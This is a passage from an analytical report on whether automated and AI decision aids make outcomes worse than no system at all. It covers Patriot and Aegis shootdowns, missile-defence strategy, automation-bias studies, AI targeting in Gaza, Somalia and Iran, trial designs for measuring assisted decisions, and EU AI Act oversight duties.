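The shootdowns also led the Air Force to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. If it had, the loss of that defence could have killed more people than the shootdowns did.

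The Army later added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He still supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of missiles, because such a salvo could overwhelm people trying to approve every shot.

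### Aegis and the airliner

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radars and missiles, can also fire automatically. Scharre contrasts the Navy's use of automation with the Army's. An Aegis captain decides in advance which kinds of object the system may engage and whether a person must approve each shot, and the crew rehearses these rules. A physical key can prevent any weapon from firing. The Army's Patriot had an automatic mode that was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Hawley counts nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that do dangerous work reliably, but says Patriot units do not qualify.

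On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew, which was also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was a fighter descending towards them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on a machine. The term fits loosely, since the crew seem to have misread the data under stress rather than weighed it and decided not to trust it. Either way, the Defense Science Board's proposed remedy for Patriot, more control by operators, would not have saved the airliner. Such errors are not limited to American crews. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines both cases along with the shootdowns of a Malaysian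 airliner in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020.

### When a working shield leaves its owner less safe

A missile defence can perform exactly as designed and still leave a country worse off, because an attacker who can see the shield chooses a response after the defender has committed to it. Suppose an attacker would launch 100 missiles at an undefended country, and a shield stops 60% of whatever the attacker launches. If the attacker still launches 100, 40 arrive. If the attacker launches 250, 100 arrive, the same as with no shield. Above 250, the country is worse off than if it had built nothing. In general, a shield that stops a share *s* of missiles leaves the defender worse off when the attacker multiplies the number launched by more than:

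1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

The formula assumes that the shield stops the same share of a large attack as of a small one, but a real shield has a limited number of interceptors. If the shield in the example can stop at most 60 missiles, the attacker needs to launch 160 for 100 to arrive. The table gives the break-even multiple under each assumption.

| Share of the first 100 missiles stopped | Shield always stops the same share | Shield runs out of interceptors |
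|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.0 times |

A nearly perfect shield with a fixed stock of interceptors therefore stops being an advantage once the attacker doubles the attack.

Charles Glaser's 1984 article *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* contains the best-known version of the strategic argument. Van Evera and Miller (1986) reprinted it in a collection on Star Wars, President Reagan's planned missile shield. At the time, each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, which deterred both from attacking. Glaser argued that they would not necessarily be safer if both had effective defences. Neither could be sure that its shield would keep working as the other's weapons improved, so each would have reason to fear the other and compete in an arms race. Conventional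 war might also become more likely if leaders were less afraid that it would turn nuclear.

A leaky shield may also encourage a first strike. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 missiles and a shield that can stop 300. If A waits and B launches all its missiles, 700 get through. If A instead strikes first and destroys 700 of B's missiles, A's shield can stop the remaining 300. John Pike made this point in *Star Wars* (1986), a published debate, with the saying that a leaking umbrella works better in a drizzle than in a downpour. In a crisis, each country would know that the other had more to gain from striking first, so waiting would look more dangerous.

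### Confidence in the shield

Leaders who feel protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that if somebody oversold a missile defence to a president in a crisis, the president might make catastrophic decisions. It thought this risk alone might make the country less safe with the system than without it.

The break-even formula can include this risk. The expected number of missile hits is the chance of an attack, times the number of missiles launched, times the share that gets through. With a shield that stops 60% of missiles, the defender is worse off if the product of the first two rises by a factor of more than 2.5. If bolder conduct makes an attack twice as likely, the attacker needs to launch only 25% more missiles to cancel the shield's benefit. If it makes an attack more than 2.5 times as likely, the shield does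 harm even if the attacker adds no missiles.

Overestimating the shield makes such conduct more likely. Suppose advisers tell a president that it stops 90% of missiles when it really stops 60%, and the opponent has ten. The president would expect one missile to get through, when the average would be four. If the interceptions succeed or fail independently, the president would also put the chance of stopping all ten at 35%, when it is really 0.6%.

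### Replies to the argument

Supporters of missile defence object that the defender can respond too. Chapline (1986) points out that the argument assumes the United States could not answer a Soviet build-up by slightly increasing its defences. Whether it could afford to depends on relative cost. In the first example, the attacker needs 150 extra missiles to restore the original damage, and has little reason to build them if the defender can stop them for less than they cost. Critics of Reagan's plan held that attacking would always cost less than defending, while the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued the opposite. The answer depends on the technology of the day, so neither side's position from the 1980s settles the dispute now.

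Another reply is that rivals build missiles for their own reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race* notes that China had been modernising and expanding its forces for years, and argues that a shield would make costly missile programmes less attractive to countries such as North Korea. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from case studies of Israel and China, arguing that opponents see a credible shield as an attempt to escape retaliation and so add offensive weapons. Growth in an arsenal after a rival builds a shield does not by itself support either argument, because the arsenal might have grown anyway.

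The argument is also much weaker against a small opponent. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, say that if defence were only against a few hostile states with small missile forces, it would be a "normal" security issue, and the questions would be whether it worked and what risks it addressed. A country with five missiles may be unable to build another eight, and an accidental launch involves no response to the shield.

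Brookings' *Limited National and Allied Missile Defense* replies that Glaser and Fetter underestimate how important missile defences might be, but agrees that they could do more harm than good if Russia and China are not reassured. Brookings' *Defending America* adds that a hasty deployment could cause harm that missile calculations omit, by disrupting joint work to secure Russia's nuclear weapons and making Russia and China less willing to stop dangerous weapons from spreading.

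A shield that stops 60% of an attack can be a clear gain against one opponent and a loss against another. Tests measure how much it stops, but whether it is better than no shield depends just as much on how the opponent and the defender's own leaders respond to it.

### How people use military advice from an AI

The Patriot crews accepted wrong output, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied what makes people make each kind of error. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

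Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

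People's willingness to change their answer on an AI's advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of changing their answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

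Several features of the study limit that conclusion. The 20%, 25% and 16% count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher figure does not by itself mean more automation bias. Participants also averaged only 53% correct in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Very few had much AI knowledge, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the curve is uncertain at the high-knowledge end.

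There is better evidence that AI background helps in the results for people who had done badly in practice. When those with little background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, about half of the changes were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot of background. If only half of the changes are corrections, the advice introduces as many errors as it corrects.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers estimate that, on the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's answer 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

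The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as widespread algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they report 516 such trials for cadets, who should have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524 easy rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include trials in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

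The cadets' advantage may not come from their training. They were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Neither experiment reproduces the conditions in a Patriot battery, where the system may have been right for weeks and a mistake can kill someone.

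### AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies now use AI to help choose targets as well as to warn of attacks. Decision-support systems sort through images and intelligence and identify or recommend targets for people to approve. According to Kahn and colleagues, Israel used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta and other systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven.

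Maven's speed is better documented than its accuracy. Research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

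If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets about 1% of the staff time it did before. Many of the 2,000 may have done routine work that software does better, but some probably caught mistakes. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

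Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less often in snow. Maven may have improved in the more than two years since. The figures also compare people alone with the AI alone, so they do not show how well soldiers did with Maven's help.

The claims about Lavender are more serious and less certain. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten, and that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.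 They think the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

| | Maven | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Reported in Iran | Reported in Gaza, though the Israeli military disputes how it worked |
| Error rate | About 40% on tanks in 2024, for the AI alone | About 10%, alleged by unnamed officers |
| Review time per target | Not established | About 20 seconds, alleged and disputed |
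| Same force without the system | No measured comparison | No measured comparison |

Judging whether Lavender was worse than no AI would require knowing its error rate, how often analysts working without it marked the wrong people, and how many people they would have marked. If commanders loosened their standards when they adopted the system, the looser standards could have caused much of the harm by themselves, as the repayment rules did in the Dutch benefits scandal.

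### More strikes and more errors

A targeting system can reduce the share of strikes that go wrong and still increase civilian deaths, because it makes more strikes possible. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes and ten hit the wrong target. An AI that cuts the error rate by 60% reduces that to four in every 100. If the force then makes 250 strikes, ten again hit the wrong target, and beyond 250, more do than before. The force may still decide that the additional correct strikes are worth the extra errors, but it cannot claim that the AI reduced civilian harm.

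American strikes in Somalia offer the closest thing to a comparison with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm from these strikes increased after the military introduced the AI system Maven, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept, also reports that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven made targeting more accurate.

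This is good evidence that Maven had not visibly made war safer for civilians in Somalia, but weak evidence that it caused the increase. According to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises the investigation, the number of strikes also rose, and policy changes contributed. A permissive policy would have increased strikes and deaths even without AI. To separate the effects of Maven and policy, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and what share of strikes killed civilians with and without it.

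Individual cases raise the same difficulty. During the 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends, and the worker lost his right arm. The detection was correct, and the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle. Soldiers without Maven might have made the same mistake or never noticed the vehicle.

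*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike would count against AI targeting if an AI had helped select the school or shortened the time for checking it, and if people working without AI would probably have recognised it as a school.

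No public measurements compare a force using one of these systems with the same force without it. Such a comparison would need the number of targets proposed, how many of those people rejected and how long they took to decide, as well as the number of strikes and civilian deaths with and without the system. It would also need an independent count of errors, because an army that investigates few of its strikes, like a tax office that audits few returns, learns about only some of its mistakes. After the Syrian strike, the American military rejected the farm worker's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

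## How to test whether a system is worse than nothing

An AI's accuracy on a test set, a collection of past cases with known answers, does not show whether staff do better with it than without it. Test accuracy may also overstate the AI's accuracy at work, where, as *TRIAGE* points out, people face time pressure, interruptions and missing information. To learn whether a system is worse than nothing, an organisation has to compare its own results with and without the system, on the same kinds of cases over the same period.

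### Silent runs and trials

The safest first step is a silent run, in which the organisation connects the AI to its live cases and records the output but hides it from the people making the decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British researchers evaluated a chest X-ray tool this way and used the results to configure it before anyone relied on it.

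A silent run also measures the baseline, because it records what staff decide without help. Once the right answers are known, the organisation can see how often the AI is right where its staff are wrong. If that hardly ever happens, it can reject the system at this stage. Even if it happens often, a silent run cannot show whether staff would misuse the advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent run also cannot directly show any saving in workload or reporting time. Researchers quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* want silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI.

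Measuring the effect of advice requires a trial that randomly assigns who sees it. Researchers can also compare both groups with the AI alone by scoring its recorded answers, without letting it make any decisions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone.

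Without an unassisted comparison, it is easy to blame the AI for errors people would have made anyway. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports 93 assisted diagnoses that matched a wrong answer from the AI. In 81 of them, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so the AI introduced at most 12 of the errors.

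### Randomly showing judges a risk score

A court experiment shows how to run such a trial when nobody can observe all the right answers. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant or require bail.

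*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but chose at random whether the judge would see it. Any systematic difference between decisions made with and without the recommendation must therefore come from showing it.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
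|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose release, algorithm recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, algorithm recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge chose bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, but they required bail at almost the same rate.

Agreement does not show which decisions were right. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a new crime, but it never learns what a defendant held on bail would have done if released. Tax offices face the same selective labels problem.

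Random assignment gets round the problem, because both groups should contain the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases each of these defendants or imposes unnecessary bail. If judges who see the recommendation release more of them, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on exactly that many fewer:

change in unnecessary bail = harmless releases without the recommendation − harmless releases with it

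Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, judges release 750 people, of whom 200 commit a new crime and 550 do not. With it, they release 740, of whom 180 commit a new crime and 560 do not. Harmful releases fall by 20 and harmless releases rise by 10, so unnecessary bail decisions fall by 10. The recommendation prevents 30 errors, although nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions either group contains. If one kind of error is worse, the researchers can weight the two changes before adding them.

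The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so a defendant must not know whether the judge saw it. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released, even if bail would not have prevented the crime.

The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so the data give only a range for how it would have compared with the judges. Among the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the two disagreed in 284. The outcome is known only for the 195 in which the judge chose release, not the 89 in which the judge chose bail. If a quarter of the 195 defendants committed a new crime, which is the rate across the whole dataset, the judge was right in 146 of those cases and the algorithm in 49. Even if the algorithm was right in all 89 of the others, its total would be 138, fewer than the judge's 146.

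### What the court experiment found

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judges' overall error rate, their harmful releases or their unnecessary bail decisions. The estimates were fairly precise, so the recommendation was probably close to useless in these cases, and slightly worse than nothing after counting the cost of producing it.

The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that, with new crime as the outcome, judges alone are preferable to the algorithm alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show that either is better. Llama 3, an old language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

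Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, because the results cover only about 40% of the cases in the experiment. However, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider evidence on AI in judicial decisions, similarly finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How people change as they use a system

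The court experiment assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. The assumption fails if people learn from the AI, come to depend on it or start ignoring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

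Randomising by case can give the wrong answer when doctors come to rely on the AI. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's accuracy by 4 points when she first uses it, but her growing reliance on it lowers her accuracy by 6 points if she sees it on every case. Full deployment would leave her 2 points less accurate than she was without the AI. In a trial that shows her the AI on a random half of cases, she might develop only half as much reliance, as in one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, and lose 3 points instead of 6. The trial would then show a gain of 1 point, even though full deployment would do harm.

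Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead. Some always have the AI, some never have it, some receive it at staggered dates and some lose it at staggered dates. Four comparisons on the same date then separate the effects:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Always had the AI against never had it | Total effect of deployment |
| Just received the AI against never had it | Immediate effect |
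| Always had the AI against just received it | Effect of getting used to it |
| Just lost the AI against never had it | Change in unassisted performance |

If the AI does harm at first but people get better at using it, an organisation can have them practise on simulated cases before they use it on real ones. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, the organisation can interview people to find out whether they are trusting it too much or ignoring it.

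With 12 periods, the design has 24 different patterns of access, so it needs at least 24 participants, and more to give precise answers. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that small organisations may do better to give half their staff the AI for the whole trial and the other half no AI, because this measures the total effect more precisely.

### Tests for harms that a short trial misses

Skill loss may take longer to appear than most trials last, so staff need regular retests without the AI. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish colonoscopy result, researchers would need at least 800 examinations done without the AI before its introduction and another 800 after. They would also need a comparison group that never used the AI, because patients and workload can change too.

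An organisation can test whether it still has enough people and working procedures to manage without an AI system by switching the system off for a shift and recording how much work staff complete and how many errors they make. Retests of individuals cannot show this. The organisation should switch off every tool that relies on the same supplier at the same time, because an outage at the supplier would disable them all. Where a mistake could kill someone, it should run the test in a simulator.

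When opponents adapt to a model, the change shows up in the cases the model does not flag. Suppose an office investigates 500 flagged cases out of 10,000 and finds 75 frauds. It also inspects 200 of the other 9,500 at random and finds one, which implies about 48 missed frauds. The next year it again finds 75 frauds among the flagged cases but four in the random sample, which implies 190 missed frauds. The share of fraud that the model flags has fallen from about 61% to 28%. Even so, the office finds far more fraud than it would with 700 random inspections, which would catch about 19 of the estimated 265 frauds. The increase from one fraud to four in the random sample could also be chance, so the office should inspect more cases or combine several years before acting.

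Testers can measure over-reliance by deliberately giving users wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, in the trial of 44 trained physicians described earlier, those who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those who received errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores there fell by about 23 points. The error rate at which the AI stops helping also depends on how the physicians would have scored alone, which the trial did not measure. If they would have scored 80%, the AI stops helping once about 21% of its advice is wrong, and if they would have scored 75%, once about 43% is wrong.

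Planted errors also need to be as convincing as real ones. Chanda and colleagues report that physicians resisted 92% of wrong recommendations without a supporting citation but only 35% of those with one. Errors planted without citations would make the physicians look far more vigilant than they are. As the Ohio State researchers advise, tests should cover good, mediocre and poor advice, using past or simulated cases so that no patient receives bad care.

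### One rule for deciding

These measurements can go into a single rule. Deployment is better than the baseline if this sum is positive:

(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *e*) × G − *e* × L − C] − *q* × D − O

As in the earlier formulas, *e* is the share of wrong advice, G the average gain when the advice is right, L the average loss when it is wrong and *q* the share of cases handled without the AI. C is the cost of running the system and checking its output, D is how much worse staff do without the AI than they did before it was deployed, and O is the average loss from opponents who adapt.

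Organisations should measure G and L from what staff do with the AI's advice. G and L then account for good advice that staff ignore, AI errors that they catch, and errors that staff and the AI both make. The table gives invented figures, in euros per case.

| Term | Example | How to measure it | Worse than nothing if, other terms unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, gain when right | €10 | Trial with and without the AI | Below €7.55 |
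| L, loss when wrong | €50 | Same trial, plus planted errors | Above €78 |
| *e*, share of wrong advice | 8% | Independent checks of live cases | Above 11.8% |
| C, running and checking | €2 | Timed work | Above €4.25 |
| *q*, share of cases without the AI | 5% | Records of outages and use | Above 24% |
| D, lost skill or capacity | €8 | Unassisted retests and rehearsed withdrawals | Above €51 |
| O, loss to opponents | €0.50 | Random inspections | Above €2.64 |

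With these figures the system is worth €2.14 per case. The last column gives a switch-off threshold for each term, but an organisation should also track the total. If the error rate rose to 10%, the cost of checking to €3 and the loss to opponents to €1, the system would lose €0.45 per case even though no term had crossed its own threshold.

Small samples can trigger a switch-off by chance. If the AI's true error rate stays at 8% and the office checks 50 cases a month, the measured rate will exceed 11.8% in about one month in five. With 200 checks a month, this happens in about one month in 30.

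Once staff have lost skill, switching the system off does not immediately restore the baseline. Suppose the error rate reaches 13%, so the system loses €0.71 per case compared with never having adopted it. If staff have lost skill worth €8 per case, the office will do €8 per case worse than the baseline after switching off, until they recover. Each month at that level would take about ten months of avoided losses to repay. An office that wants to be able to reverse its decision therefore has to maintain its fallback from the start.

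### The cost of waiting

Testing delays the benefits of a good system. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it delayed adoption. But waiting would have spared patients at the American facilities the extra biopsies that came with the older mammography software.

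The value of waiting depends on how sure the organisation is about the system's effect. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month and believes there is a 70% chance that a system gains €2 per case and a 30% chance that it loses €4. Assume also that six months of testing would show which is true.

| Policy | Expected gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere and never test | €12,000 |
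| Test for six months without deploying, then deploy if it helps | €75,600 |
| Deploy to a random half for six months, then decide | €76,200 |

Testing is worth far more than the six months of benefit it delays, because it could prevent four and a half years of losses. If the office were 95% sure that the system helped, a test without deployment would justify a delay of at most about six months. Random partial deployment is usually better, since it gives some people the benefit at once and provides a comparison group. When an organisation can install a system at only a few sites at a time anyway, choosing those sites at random adds almost no expense or effort.

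Systems can improve through use, so early results may understate their eventual value, but an organisation needs a comparison group to tell whether it is getting those improvements. Suppliers also update models often, so the version tested may have been replaced by the time a trial ends. If a small group of staff were willing to work permanently without the AI, the organisation could check whether each new version still does better than no AI.

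An organisation can also prevent harm by limiting which cases get advice, though this cannot make uninformative advice useful. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) explores training an AI to advise only where its advice is likely to improve the person's decision. In the court data, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best such policy would show the recommendation only for defendants with many risk factors, and would lower the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

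### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and stop the system. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

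The results from the 44 trained physicians suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Neither article requires anyone to show that decisions are better with the system than without it, so an organisation could comply with both and still be worse off than if it had no system.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Systems in the first group that are already on the market by the 2027 date are covered only if they are substantially modified afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

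These duties don't cover many of the systems discussed in earlier sections. The Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes, and its high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.
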